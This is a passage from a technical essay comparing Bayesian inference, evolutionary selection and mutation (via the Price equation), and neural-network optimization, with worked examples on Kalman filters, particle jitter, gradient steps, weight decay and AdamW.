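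The result depends on when one counts the population. Counting after the swap gives an expected rate of 0.608, a prediction for the next toss. Counting after the update gives 0.62, an estimate for the toss that has just happened. Akyıldız derives a second evolutionary model for this case, with mutation first and selection afterwards. Iacovacci calls the two orders mathematically equivalent, but *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (Pathiraja and Wacker, 2024) states that they are not equivalent in discrete time. A long alternation of mutation and selection contains the same steps in either case, so the disagreement is only about a single round from the same starting shares. In that round the two orders give different results, and the difference vanishes as the steps become shorter.

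Movement also makes old data less relevant. For an unchanging coin, a head and a tail leave the expected rate at 0.5 in either order. With the swaps, a head followed by a tail gives 0.485, because the coin may have changed since the head. According to Akyıldız, the influence of past observations fades exponentially in many practical models. He therefore argues that evolution is closer to tracking than to estimating the fixed parameters of a statistical model, which he calls learning. He thinks this would be true even if mutation rates evolved to suit the environment.

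Data can help show whether the hidden quantity moves. A model's probability for a sequence of data is the product of its average likelihoods at each step. For a head followed by a tail, this is 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19 if the coin never changes and 0.5 × 0.392 = 0.196 with the swaps. Two tosses barely distinguish the models, but a long record could. Akyıldız suggests that biologists could use average fitness in a similar way to compare mutation mechanisms.

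The Kalman filter, a standard method in engineering, applies the same two steps to quantities with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Suppose a tank of water is estimated to be 10 degrees warmer than the room, with a variance of 4, and a thermometer whose error also has a variance of 4 shows a difference of 13 degrees. The estimate and the reading are equally precise, so the new estimate is halfway between them, at 11.5, and its variance falls to 2. If the difference shrinks by a tenth before the next reading, the prediction is 10.35. Over the full cycle, the selection term is +1.5 and the transmission term is −1.15.

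Frank also treats the Kalman filter as a case of the Price equation, but he measures the change from just before a reading to just after it. That step includes the +1.5 but not the cooling, so the transmission term is empty. Random disturbances to the temperature that average to zero wouldn't change either figure, but they would increase the variance of the prediction.

### Filters with a wrong model

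A filter can perform badly if its model of how the hidden state moves is wrong. Engineers often respond by deliberately widening the filter's distribution, which they call covariance inflation. Pathiraja and Wacker (2024), in *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, reproduce this widening through fitness rather than mutation, although mutation also spreads out a population. In their equations, mutation is only the predicted movement of the hidden state.

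The fitness function has two adjustable numbers, r and s. The first, r, sets how strongly a poor match to the data reduces fitness. A positive s raises the fitness of hypotheses close to the population's average, and a negative s raises the fitness of those that differ from it. Setting r = 1 and s = 0 gives the exact filter. Any nonzero s makes fitness depend on the rest of the population, which Harper had identified as the feature that Bayesian inference lacks. Both numbers affect the selection term and leave the mutation step unchanged.

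Pathiraja and Wacker analysed a filter whose model omits a constant drift in the hidden state. For one test system, which had a large drift, their formulas give the following long-run values.

| r | s | Variance according to the filter | Actual mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 10.7 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 0.13 | −1.18 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The exact filter for the wrong model has an error about 34 times its stated variance. It responds too weakly to new data and lags behind the drifting state. The population's average responds in proportion to the population's variance times r − s. Setting r to 30 makes selection very strong, which reduces the error but narrows the population so much that the stated variance is far too small. With r = 0.13 and s = −1.18, weak selection leaves the population wide, and its average responds as strongly as it does with r = 30. The error is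 equally low, and the stated variance matches it.

Infinitely many pairs of r and s minimize the error in this setting, but only one also gives the correct variance. The formulas closely matched Pathiraja and Wacker's simulations of two systems, averaged over 5,000 sets of noisy observations. In the second system, the missing drift was much smaller, and the best pair, r = 0.99 and s = −0.0135, was almost the exact filter.

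These optimal values apply to a linear system with one hidden variable. They also depend on the size of the missing drift, which the filter's user doesn't know. The analysis therefore shows that a good setting exists, but finding it in practice would require some tuning.

### Samples that move

Computers often can't keep track of every hypothesis, so they represent the distribution by a finite sample of hypotheses, called particles. A common method weights each particle in proportion to its likelihood, then draws a new sample in which particles with high weights appear several times and others disappear. If the hidden quantity doesn't change, this process never produces a new value, and after enough rounds most of the sample consists of copies of a few original particles.

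The usual remedy is jitter, a small random shift to each particle. Pathiraja and Wacker describe such a mutation or exploration step as helpful when there are many unknowns and necessary when a program uses particles. Jitter is blind, meaning its direction doesn't depend on what would improve the fit to the data. It fills the transmission term, but if the shifts average to zero for every particle, the term is also zero on average.

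Jitter makes the estimate less precise. Suppose a program jitters each particle's rate by about 0.02 after every toss of a coin with a fixed rate near 0.6. The standard deviation of the estimate then levels off at about 0.1. Exact updating would reach that level after about 25 tosses and then keep reducing it. The program in effect treats the coin's rate as if it wandered by 0.02 per toss. Some methods avoid this loss of precision by choosing random moves that leave the posterior unchanged, which noisy gradient steps can do approximately.

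A program can also carry out the update itself by moving particles instead of reweighting them. In the water tank example, reweighting takes a distribution with mean 10 and variance 4 to one with mean 11.5 and variance 2. The same result follows if every particle keeps its weight and moves from x to 11.5 + 0.71(x − 10), so that a particle at 10 moves to 11.5 and one at 12 moves to 12.9. Every relative fitness is then 1, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term is +1.5. Pathiraja and Wacker explain how to find such movements for more general distributions. Unlike jitter, this change is directed, because its direction depends on the data.

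Widening can move between the terms in the same way. In the particle version of Pathiraja and Wacker's filter, a negative s adds a push on each particle away from the average. These pushes average to zero, so they enter the transmission term without changing its total.

### Values that depend on the probabilities

The transmission term can be nonzero even when no hypothesis changes and no particle moves, because of the value chosen for averaging. This happens with the normalized likelihood, which is the likelihood divided by its current average. Frank points out that the average of the normalized likelihood is always 1, so the selection and transmission terms must cancel.

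In the coin example, the normalized likelihoods of a head start at 0.4, 1 and 1.6. Their variance is 0.24, which is also the selection term. The update raises the average likelihood of a head from 0.5 to 0.62. Dividing by 0.62 instead of 0.5 lowers the normalized likelihoods to 0.323, 0.806 and 1.290. The transmission term is therefore 0.133 × (−0.077) + 0.333 × (−0.194) + 0.533 × (−0.310) = −0.24. If the likelihoods are not normalized, their average still rises from 0.5 to 0.62, but the transmission term is zero.

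The result is even more extreme when the trait is a hypothesis's own probability. All three probabilities start at 0.333, so there is no variation and the selection term is zero. After the toss they are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, and their average, weighted by these same probabilities, is 0.413. The transmission term accounts for the whole increase of 0.08, even though the update is still exactly Bayesian.

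### Whether mutation breaks the analogy

Iacovacci objects that the Bayesian analogy holds only for pure selection in infinite populations and fails when there is mutation. He cites Akyıldız's result as evidence that the equation combining selection and mutation isn't a Bayesian update, and proposes treating mutations as natural experiments instead.

Iacovacci's own analysis divides each generation into a Bayesian update (selection) and a random transition (mutation), which are the two steps of inference in a hidden Markov model. Selection and mutation together are therefore still Bayesian inference, but they don't amount to a single application of Bayes' rule to a fixed set of hypotheses, because mutation lets the hidden quantity change between generations.

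Changing the units can make the transmission term empty again. For the worn coin, suppose each hypothesis is a whole history, such as "0.2 at this toss and 0.23 at the next", and its value is the rate at the next toss. The average value is 0.5 before the head and 0.608 after it. The histories don't change, so the selection term is +0.108 and the transmission term is empty. In the original units, the same increase consisted of +0.12 from selection and −0.012 from transmission. The rule about zero priors also applies again, because a history with a prior probability of zero can never gain any.

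This reply shows that the mathematics matches, but a real population may not make good inferences about its environment. It can do so only if the best type changes over time with roughly the same probabilities as the mutations. In the earlier haploid example, type A was always fitter than type B but could mutate to it. In the Bayesian interpretation, each generation supplies evidence that favours A by two to one, but the model includes a 10% chance that A turns into B before the next observation. A's share therefore settles at 0.8. Without mutation it would approach 1, which is the better answer when A is always fitter.

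## Where the gradient step itself belongs

An ordinary training run is a population of one, so its selection term is zero at every step and its transmission term is the whole change in the parameter vector. In the earlier example, a gradient step with η = 0.1 moved a parameter from 2 to 2.6, with Cov(w, θ) = 0 and E(wΔθ) = 0.6.

The gradient step belongs in the transmission term, along with mutation. This follows from the definitions by arithmetic and needs no theory of learning. Unlike mutation, which is blind, the step is directed, because the algorithm computes which way is uphill before taking it.

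Adding more networks doesn't by itself change the result. Suppose two runs start at 2 and 4, and the best value is 5. After one step they are at 2.6 and 4.2, and the average has risen from 3 to 3.4. The runs have different values but count equally, so both have fitness w = 1, the selection term is zero and the transmission term is +0.4. Selection enters only when someone drops or copies a run. If the experimenter then replaces the run at 2.6 with a copy of the run at 4.2, the run that started at 4 has w = 2 and the other has w = 0. The selection term is +1, the transmission term is 0.5 × 2 × 0.2 = +0.2, and the average goes from 3 to 4.2. Frank mentions training methods that alternate gradient steps with replacing weak networks with copies of strong ones.

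Read literally, then, the Price equation gives selection no part in ordinary training. Frank nevertheless derives the gradient step from the selection term.

### From a covariance to a gradient

Frank's derivation begins with a weighted population of parameter vectors. As before, the selection term is the variance times the slope of fitness against value, here called f:

Cov(w, θ) = Var(θ) × f

As the population shrinks towards a point, the fitness curve across it becomes almost straight, so f approaches the derivative of relative fitness at the mean. Relative fitness is raw fitness F(θ) divided by its average, so in this limit the derivative is F′/F, the slope of log F. If raw fitness is e^U, where U is performance, then log F is U, and f becomes the gradient ∇U that a training algorithm uses.

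But the variance also shrinks, so the product of f and the variance goes to zero even as f settles on a useful value. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) illustrates this with the descendants of a single asexual individual. The population starts with no variance, so its average doesn't move in the first generation, however steep the slope. Mutation then adds a variance of μ², so the next change in the average is μ² times the slope. The change after that is 2μ² times the slope, and so on until the population becomes too wide for the approximation.

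To make a point move, Frank replaces the variance with a scaling M that comes from elsewhere. He argues that M and f are enough to calculate the change in the mean, without the shares of the individual vectors. The formula therefore works equally well whether M is a measured variance or a number that a programmer picked. Setting M = η gives the ordinary gradient step. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, so its M is the inverse of the curvature. For the parameter at 2 with a loss of (θ − 5)², the slope of performance is 6 and the curvature of the loss is 2, so Newton's step is 3 and reaches the best value, 5, at once.

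This replacement is a choice that doesn't follow from the limit. A population that has shrunk to a point stops responding to selection, and supplying M from outside sets it moving again. Frank shows that selection and gradient training share a formula, but not that a network in training undergoes selection.

The full formula is the force-metric-bias law:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here f is the force, usually the performance gradient, and M is the metric, which rescales it. The bias b contains other systematic changes, such as momentum, and ξ is noise that averages to zero. Frank obtains Mf from the selection term and b from the transmission term. His law thus puts the gradient step on the selection side, whereas the literal calculation for a single vector puts it entirely under transmission. (Grimmer objects that the law classifies algorithms without identifying evolutionary mechanisms that could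 carry them out.)

Biologists already had a formula of the form Mf. The Lande equation, or multivariate breeder's equation, predicts the change in the average values of a set of traits by multiplying the traits' genetic variances and covariances by the slopes of log mean fitness. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) interprets it as gradient ascent, with the covariances of the traits setting the scale of movement. Unlike the learning rate η, which a programmer can set to any number, these variances and covariances have to be measured.

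### How close the two steps come

In one example, a normally distributed population has mean 1 and variance 0.01, and raw fitness is exp(−θ²/2), which is highest at θ = 0. Selection moves the mean to 1/1.01, or about 0.9901, a change of about −0.0099. No unit changes its value, so the transmission term is zero. In a second example, a single vector starts at 1, and its performance is the log of that fitness, −θ²/2. The slope at 1 is −1, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the vector by −0.01. With only one vector, there is no variation to select on, so the selection term is zero and the whole change is in the transmission term.

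The agreement depends on the size of the step.

| Variance, or learning rate | Change through selection | Change through a gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −0.0909 | −0.1 |
| 0.01 | −0.0099 | −0.01 |
| 0.001 | −0.000999 | −0.001 |

Grimmer gives the general formula behind the middle column. For a variance V and a second derivative H of log fitness (here −1), the change is the slope divided by (1/V − H). If V is small compared with 1/|H|, this is close to V times the slope. The formula assumes an asexual population with a bell-shaped distribution, log fitness that is roughly quadratic over several standard deviations, and fitness that doesn't depend on how common each type is.

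Selection and gradient descent can match closely over one step but diverge over many, because selection reduces the population's variance. The variance falls from 0.01 to 0.0099 in the first generation and keeps falling. After 100 generations without mutation, the population's mean is 0.5, while 100 gradient steps bring the single vector to 0.366. After 1,000, the figures are 0.09 and 0.00004. Selection can stay close to the gradient steps only if something restores the variance. If mutation adds about 0.0001 per generation, enough to hold the variance at 0.01, the mean after 100 generations is 0.370. These mutations average to zero, so they add nothing to the total of the transmission term, but without them the later selection terms would be much smaller.

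Selection also can move a population only in directions in which it varies. Suppose performance has the same slope for two parameters, but only the first varies in the population. Selection changes the average of the first but not the second, whereas a gradient step changes both. A population of 100 networks varies in at most 99 independent directions, even if each network has a million parameters. Frank treats avoiding this restriction as the main advantage of choosing M instead of taking it from the population's variation.

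Another difference appears when steps are large. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (Ridenhour, 2026) studies repeated use of the breeder's equation with a given genetic variance. For a single trait and a quadratic peak, the trait average overshoots the peak if the variance times the curvature exceeds 1, and moves further from it every generation if the product exceeds 2. Gradient ascent has the same limits, with the learning rate in place of the variance. With the performance function above and θ starting at 1, a learning rate of 1.7 takes θ to −0.7 and then to 0.49, while a rate of 2.2 takes it to −1.2 and then to 1.44.

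But the bell-shaped population in this example can't overshoot, however wide it is. The breeder's equation uses the curvature of log mean fitness, which is flatter for a wider population because the mean is taken over more of the peak. For a population with variance V, the curvature is 1/(1 + V), so the product of the two is V/(1 + V), which is always below 1. More generally, reweighting a population can't move its average outside the range of values already present, whereas a gradient step can.

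### Gradient steps made from random mutations

The comparison so far has used a population with a convenient shape. Other results start from random mutation and show when it produces gradient steps.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that mutates a single network by adding a small random number to every parameter, then compares the loss before and after. If the loss hasn't risen, the procedure keeps the mutant. If the loss has risen by ΔL, it keeps the mutant with probability e^(−βΔL), where β sets how strict the test is, and otherwise returns to the old network. The procedure never calculates a gradient, but for small mutations with standard deviation σ, the average change is the same as in gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

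With σ = 0.1 and β = 2, this learning rate is 0.01. For a loss of θ²/2 and a network at θ = 1, the formula predicts an average change of −0.01 per round. The exact average is −0.0091, because mutations of this size are slightly too large for the formula to be accurate. A typical mutation is about ten times larger than the average movement, so any one run is very noisy. Over 100 rounds on a constant slope of 1, the systematic movement adds up to about 1, and the random scatter is about as large.

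Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on networks learning a sine wave. When they accepted only mutants that didn't raise the loss, the average of 1,000 runs of a 90-parameter network closely followed the corresponding form of gradient descent, as did the average of 100 runs of a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. When they also accepted some harmful mutations, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs still roughly followed it. With large enough mutations, the average no longer matched gradient descent.

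Whitelam and colleagues stress that their method needs no population. The runs they averaged were independent, and none gained weight at the expense of another. If we compare the network before and after a full round, we have one unit with a fitness of 1, so any change goes into the transmission term.

Dividing the round into two stages gives a different answer. Suppose the old network is at 1 and the mutant is at 0.9. Producing the mutant turns one network into a pair with an average of 0.95, so the transmission term is −0.05. Accepting the mutant gives it a fitness of 2 and the old network a fitness of 0, so the selection term is also −0.05. Rejecting it instead makes the selection term +0.05 and returns the average to 1. Mutations in the two directions are equally likely, so the transmission term from the first stage averages to zero over many rounds. The whole average movement of −0.0091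 comes from selection between the old network and the mutant.

Ordinary gradient training has no such stage. The algorithm calculates a direction and moves the parameters that way, without producing candidates it could reject. This seems the best reason to keep the gradient step in the transmission term, even when a mutation process would have reached the same parameters.

The direction of movement doesn't depend on the exact acceptance rule. If small mutations are equally likely in every direction, each has an equally likely opposite. The uphill member of a pair survives more often than the downhill one, and the sideways movements cancel across pairs, so the average change points along the gradient. The argument requires a fixed fitness function, a genome made of continuous numbers, and mutations so small that the fitness surface is nearly straight across them. Each mutation must also spread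 or disappear before the next one arises, or recombination must mix the population so thoroughly that each mutation's success depends only on its own effect. Real populations meet these conditions only approximately.

Even then, "equivalence" may be too strong a word. A gradient step is proportional to the slope, but the average step in a mutation process depends on the acceptance rule. If the chance of acceptance changes smoothly with the fitness difference, the average step is proportional to the slope when mutations are small enough. If the process accepts every improvement and rejects every deterioration, the average step has the same length on gentle and steep slopes. Whitelam and colleagues calculate this length as σ/√(2π), or 0.04 for σ = 0.1.

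Minibatch noise also differs from mutation noise. If two parameters have an average slope of zero, but each training example pushes both up or both down, a minibatch gradient moves them together, whereas random mutations move them independently.

Popular optimizers also change the size and direction of the gradient step, so mutation and selection can still be counted as a noisy gradient method if the question is only whether selection tends to go uphill. This doesn't establish a strict equivalence, because noisy gradient methods differ in how quickly they train a network and which solution they reach. A better argument for equivalence lets the fitness function vary too. In Grimmer's model, each generation can face a different environment, much as each training step uses a different minibatch. The slope then contains a random error that several parameters can share.

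*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, by Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, also includes the minibatch in its comparison. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient training on minibatches. The paper covers algorithms that try random changes to the parameters, judge each change separately and keep the best. Its model comes from population genetics, where one beneficial mutation can take over before another appears if selection is strong and mutation is rare.

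Their theorem compares the best candidate with one gradient step on the same minibatch. The two converge as the number of candidates grows without limit and the maximum step shrinks to zero, provided the surface is smooth and its slope isn't zero. This happens because a tiny region of a smooth surface is almost a tilted plane, so its highest point lies at the edge, directly uphill from the centre. In one dimension, suppose the candidates are spread evenly from 0.99 to 1.01 and the best value is 0. The best candidate is at 0.99, and choosing it from a population with an average of 1 gives a selection term of −0.01.

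An unlimited supply of candidates is a strong assumption when there are many parameters. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction falls within a given angle of the gradient. For an angle of 60 degrees, the chance is one in four with three parameters, but only about one in 20 million with 100. Mutations less closely aligned with the gradient can still produce small improvements, as experiments by Whitelam and colleagues demonstrate, but a single step will then rarely look like a gradient step.

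The theorem also leaves out algorithms that combine the results of several candidates, such as the genetic algorithm and natural evolution strategies. Frank's law does cover natural evolution strategies, which estimate a slope from a sample of candidates and rescale it. The law is broader than the theorem but weaker, because two algorithms can both have the form Mf and still take different paths.

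### Learning inside a unit

Researchers who study cultural evolution also have to decide where learning belongs, because people often change what they learn from others. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* describes three simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which every learner has five teachers. The value is again the unpredictability of a singer's songs.

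In one simulation, singers with simpler songs attract more learners, who copy the songs with no average change in complexity. The selection term is negative and the transmission term is close to zero. In another, learners choose their teachers at random but forget details and fill the gaps with something more predictable, so the transmission term is negative and the selection term is close to zero. In a third, complex songs bring prestige and attract learners, but the learners simplify them so much that the negative transmission term outweighs the positive selection term. Average complexity falls almost identically in all three. Someone who saw only that the songs became easier to learn might attribute the whole change to selection, even in the third simulation, where selection favoured complex songs.

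Cultural models record a learner's own changes as transmission. A gradient step also counts as transmission, because it changes a unit instead of choosing among units. According to the paper, the transmission term is usually near zero in genetics because the machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever the DNA encodes. People usually copy songs or tools while pursuing their own goals, which often give them reason to change what they copy. A gradient update is even further from copying that ignores content, since its only purpose is to change the parameters in a useful direction.

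Learning enters the transmission term only if descendants inherit its results. If the experimenter in the two-run example restarted the copies from 4, the successful run's original value, instead of 4.2, the selection term would still be +1, but the transmission term would fall from +0.2 to zero. Training could then affect the outcome only by influencing which run the experimenter copied.

In Frank's simplified version of a model by Hinton and Nowlan, each individual inherits a string of 20 bits, and only one string in about a million solves the problem. During its life an individual tries random changes to its string, and it leaves more offspring if it finds the solution. An individual whose string starts closer to the solution is more likely to find it, so learning turns an isolated fitness peak into a slope that selection can climb. The offspring inherit the original string and none of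 the learned changes, so learning alters fitness, and through it the selection term, but adds nothing to the transmission term.

When offspring do inherit what a unit has learned, Frank applies the Price equation again inside each unit, which splits the outer transmission term into inner selection and inner transmission. This split is informative when the units are groups of organisms, because competition within a group appears as inner selection. But a single network still has only one parameter vector at the inner level, so its gradient step is in the inner transmission term. Frank can write that step as Mf only by choosing M, just as he did for a single run.

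### Choosing between the two accountings

The literal accounting is better for finding out what improved a set of networks. In the two-run example, it attributes +1 of the rise to deleting one run and copying the other, and +0.2 to training. Without this separation, a laboratory that starts many runs and keeps the best could credit its optimizer with gains that came from discarding the failures.

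Assigning the gradient step to the transmission term is of little use for comparing optimizers. If a single parameter moves from 1 to 0.99, the selection term is zero and the transmission term is −0.01, whether the cause was a gradient, momentum or a random jump. Frank's law separates these causes and allows a direct comparison between ordinary gradient training, which uses the same scaling in every direction, and Newton's method, which takes longer steps where the surface is less curved.

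The drawback is that M no longer has to describe anything in a population. A biologist can measure the variance of a trait and the slope of fitness separately, then multiply them to predict the response to selection. In a training run, M is part of the algorithm's design. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) makes a related point when it calls the Price equation's split an accounting correspondence, not an independent law of change. Calling Mf "selection" can also mislead readers about what would stop the process. Selection stops when a population runs out of variation, but a single network has no variation to begin with and keeps moving as long as the slope and the learning rate are above zero.

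## Weight decay and momentum: change that the current gradient does not cause

In Frank's force-metric-bias law, weight decay and momentum are part of the bias term, which contains every systematic change except the current gradient step. Weight decay and momentum together can make up most of an update.

### One step, part by part

Suppose a parameter is at 2 and the slope of performance there is −1, so a slightly lower value would be better. The optimizer has a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay with a coefficient of 0.01, and momentum with a factor of 0.9. The running average of past gradients, which momentum uses, is −2. In the simple version of momentum that Frank credits to Polyak, the optimizer adds 10% of the current gradient to 90% of the old average, then multiplies the result by the learning rate.

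| Part of the step | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Current gradient | 0.1 × 0.1 × (−1) | −0.01 |
| Momentum | 0.1 × 0.9 × (−2) | −0.18 |
| Weight decay | −0.1 × 0.01 × 2 | −0.002 |
| Total | | −0.192 |

The parameter moves to 1.808. The bias is −0.182, about 95% of the step.

If the slope were zero, the parameter would still move by −0.182, to 1.818. If the slope then stayed at zero, momentum would shrink by a tenth at each step and lower the parameter by 1.8 in total. Weight decay would never stop, but it removes only 0.1% of the parameter per step, so on its own it would take about 700 steps to halve the parameter.

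The direction of weight decay depends only on whether the parameter is above or below zero, so the change is blind but not random. Its closest analogue in genetics is mutation bias, such as the tendency of new mutations to make bodies smaller. Momentum is directed change, because past gradients determine which way it moves the parameter.

### Weight decay as a prior

Weight decay follows from a prior belief that parameters are probably close to zero. Suppose this prior is a Gaussian distribution around zero with variance s². Its logarithm is −θ²/(2s²) plus a constant. If performance U is the log-likelihood of the data, the log of the posterior is

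U − θ²/(2s²) + constant

and its slope is ∇U − θ/s². A gradient step on the posterior is therefore

Δθ = η∇U − ηλθ, with λ = 1/s²

The second part is weight decay. A coefficient λ of 0.01 corresponds to a prior with a standard deviation s of 10. In practice, U is usually an average over N training examples, so λ = 1/(Ns²). With a million examples, the same coefficient corresponds to a much stronger prior, with a standard deviation of only 0.01.

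Bayesian inference applies the prior once, in the starting shares of the hypotheses, whereas an optimizer applies the pull at every step. This does not overcount the prior, because the optimizer also reuses the data at every step. For example, suppose the data alone favour θ = 5, with U = −(θ − 5)²/2, and the prior has a variance of 4, so λ = 0.25. Exact updating gives a posterior centred on 4. Gradient training with this decay also ends at 4, because the slope of U there is 1 and the decay of 0.25 × 4 = 1 cancels it.

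Exact updating and gradient training reach the same answer but account for the change differently. Exact updating moves the average from 0 to 4 entirely through the selection term. At the end of training with a learning rate of 0.1, each step still consists of a gradient part of +0.1 and a bias of −0.1. These cancel, so there is no net change, as in mutation-selection balance.

Bayesian inference can also include a pull at every step if the quantity being estimated moves. *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods* (Aitchison, 2018) treats training as tracking a moving quantity, because the best value for one parameter changes as the other parameters change. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) explains weight decay as the filter's prediction step. Between minibatches, the filter predicts where the best value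 will go by multiplying its current estimate by a number slightly below 1. This is the same kind of prediction step as for the worn coin, and it enters the transmission term in the same way.

In the coin example, the movement was a real change in the coin. Aitchison's filter instead assumes the shrinkage to keep its estimates from growing without limit, and the best parameters of a real network may not drift toward zero. The filtering argument therefore shows that weight decay has a consistent Bayesian interpretation, but not that this interpretation is true of any particular network.

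### Inside or outside the loss

In L2 regularization, a programmer subtracts a penalty of λθ²/2 from performance and lets the optimizer follow the slope of the result. The programmer can instead leave performance unchanged and shrink the parameters in a separate operation.

If the parameter is again at 2 but there is no momentum, the slope with the penalty is −1 − 0.01 × 2 = −1.02, so the gradient step is −0.102 and the bias is zero. With separate decay, the gradient step is −0.1 and the bias is −0.002. The parameter ends at 1.898 in both cases. Whether the −0.002 counts as performance or as bias depends only on whether the programmer includes the penalty in performance. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that this equivalence holds for plain gradient training on minibatches.

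*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that the equivalence fails once the optimizer uses momentum. A penalty inside the loss becomes part of the gradient, so it enters the running average. With a momentum factor of 0.9, only a tenth of the penalty's effect is immediate. The rest is spread over later steps, when the parameter may have a different value.

The difference is larger under Adam, a popular optimizer. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients and divides the parameter's step by the square root of that average, which is roughly the typical size of its gradient. If the penalty is part of the gradient, Adam divides the penalty too. Suppose two parameters both equal 2, with the same learning rate and decay coefficient as before.

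| | Parameter A | Parameter B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of gradient | 10 | 0.1 |
| Pull with the penalty inside the loss | −0.0002 | −0.02 |
| Pull with separate decay | −0.002 | −0.002 |

(The table ignores the penalty's small effect on the typical gradients.) When the penalty is inside the loss, its pull on B is 100 times stronger than its pull on A, although the programmer chose the same penalty for both. Decay applied separately from the loss shrinks both by the same fraction.

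Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no single penalty coefficient can reproduce separate decay when the optimizer rescales parameters differently. If the rescaling were fixed, a different coefficient for each parameter would work, here 0.1 for A and 0.001 for B, and one could still count the decay as performance. But Adam's rescaling changes throughout training, so no fixed penalty can reproduce separate decay. Adding a penalty to the loss and decaying the weights separately are equivalent under plain gradient training, but not under Adam.

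In Loshchilov and Hutter's image recognition experiments, Adam's test error was about 15% lower with separate decay than with a penalty in the loss. Their version, AdamW, is now widely used. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) suggests that AdamW works better because it makes different groups of weights change direction at similar rates, while a penalty in the loss leaves some turning much faster than others.

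### What weight decay does in large models

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) argues that weight decay now helps mainly by stabilizing training and lowering the loss. If decay acted mainly as a prior, it would help most by reducing overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training data. But developers often train large language models on each piece of text only once, so there is less opportunity to overfit.

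The best-supported explanation is that weight decay, by limiting the size of the weights, affects how far each step turns them. Modern networks repeatedly normalize their internal signals, which makes the direction of a list of weights matter more than its length. A sideways step of 0.1 turns a list of length 10 by about 0.6 degrees, but turns it by about 1.1 degrees if decay has reduced the length to 5. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, call the learning rate divided by this length the effective learning rate. Without decay, the weights keep growing and the effective rate falls faster than the programmer intended.

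Liu and colleagues tested this explanation on a language model with 124 million parameters. They recorded the effective learning rate during a run with weight decay, then trained the same model without decay, adjusting the ordinary learning rate so that the effective rate matched. The two loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average, less than the 0.011 to 0.016 between runs that differed only in random seed. Matching the effective learning rate therefore reproduced nearly all of decay's effect on the loss without shrinking the weights.

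The −0.002 in the one-step example is therefore a poor guide to the importance of weight decay. Decay changes the weights only slightly at each step, but over many steps it keeps them small, which makes later gradient steps larger relative to the weights. Mutation had a similar indirect effect in the earlier comparison with gradient descent, where it maintained the variance that selection needed.

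The indirect effect of weight decay can continue after the decay stops. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters using Muon, an optimizer that keeps the overall size of each update roughly constant. They applied decay for the first 44% of training and then switched it off, so it contributed exactly zero to the bias for the rest of the run. At the switch, the model's loss was 0.26 higher than that of a model trained without decay, but the model caught up 73% of the way through training and finished with a loss 0.0275 lower.

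This effect persisted after decay ended because the weights were still smaller. They were 12% to 16% as large as in the run without decay when decay ended, and 60% to 66% as large at the end of training. To check that the relative size of the steps was responsible, Arefin and colleagues held the weights of a smaller model at a fixed size and imposed the relative step sizes measured in runs with and without early decay. The step sizes from the run with decay gave a final loss about 0.022 lower than those from the run without it, compared with a difference of 0.017 in the original runs. Most of the gain came from steps taken after the decay had ended.

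The effect of weight decay also depends on its timing. In models of three sizes, weight decay during the first 10% of training improved the final loss, but decay of the same strength and duration starting 60% of the way through made it worse.

Liu and colleagues explain the delay as a trade-off between faster learning and noise. Larger relative steps let a model learn faster but also make its parameters jump around more, which raises the loss. Near the end of training the steps shrink and the parameters jump around less, so the benefit of the faster learning shows in the loss. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) also reports that runs with decay start behind and finish ahead. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, the weights stayed small early on but near the end grew faster than under ordinary decay. This run finished with a lower loss than the one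 with ordinary decay, so small weights are evidently not an advantage at every stage.

Apte is more concerned with the direct pull of decay. In the example with a prior, decay held the parameter at 4 although the data favoured 5. To weaken this pull, Apte reduces the decay coefficient in proportion to the learning rate. When the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, the coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.025, and the resting point moves from 4 to about 4.88. In a model with 932 million parameters, training with this change reached the ordinary method's best loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000.

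The speedup may not have come from removing the pull. Apte's change also kept the weights from shrinking late in training, which made the late steps smaller relative to the weights. Liu and colleagues' experiment with late growth suggests that this alone could improve the loss.

Weight decay can also affect how well a model learns from later training, which the loss on training text does not measure. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of decay, then trained them further on specific tasks. Coefficients above the usual 0.1 gave better results on the tasks, sometimes even when the model had a higher loss before the further training. A one-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.71 with a coefficient of 1.0 and 2.61 with a coefficient of 0.1, but the version with more decay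 did noticeably better after further training on reasoning tasks. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result, since they limit their claim to the loss and note that two models with the same loss curve may still differ.

Weight decay also still reduces overfitting. Han and colleagues found that more decay narrowed the gap between a model's loss on new text and its loss on training text. The effect is greater when a model sees the same text many times. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that removing decay severely harmed conventional language models with a billion parameters that had gone through the same billion tokens 96 times. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

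### Momentum as stored gradients

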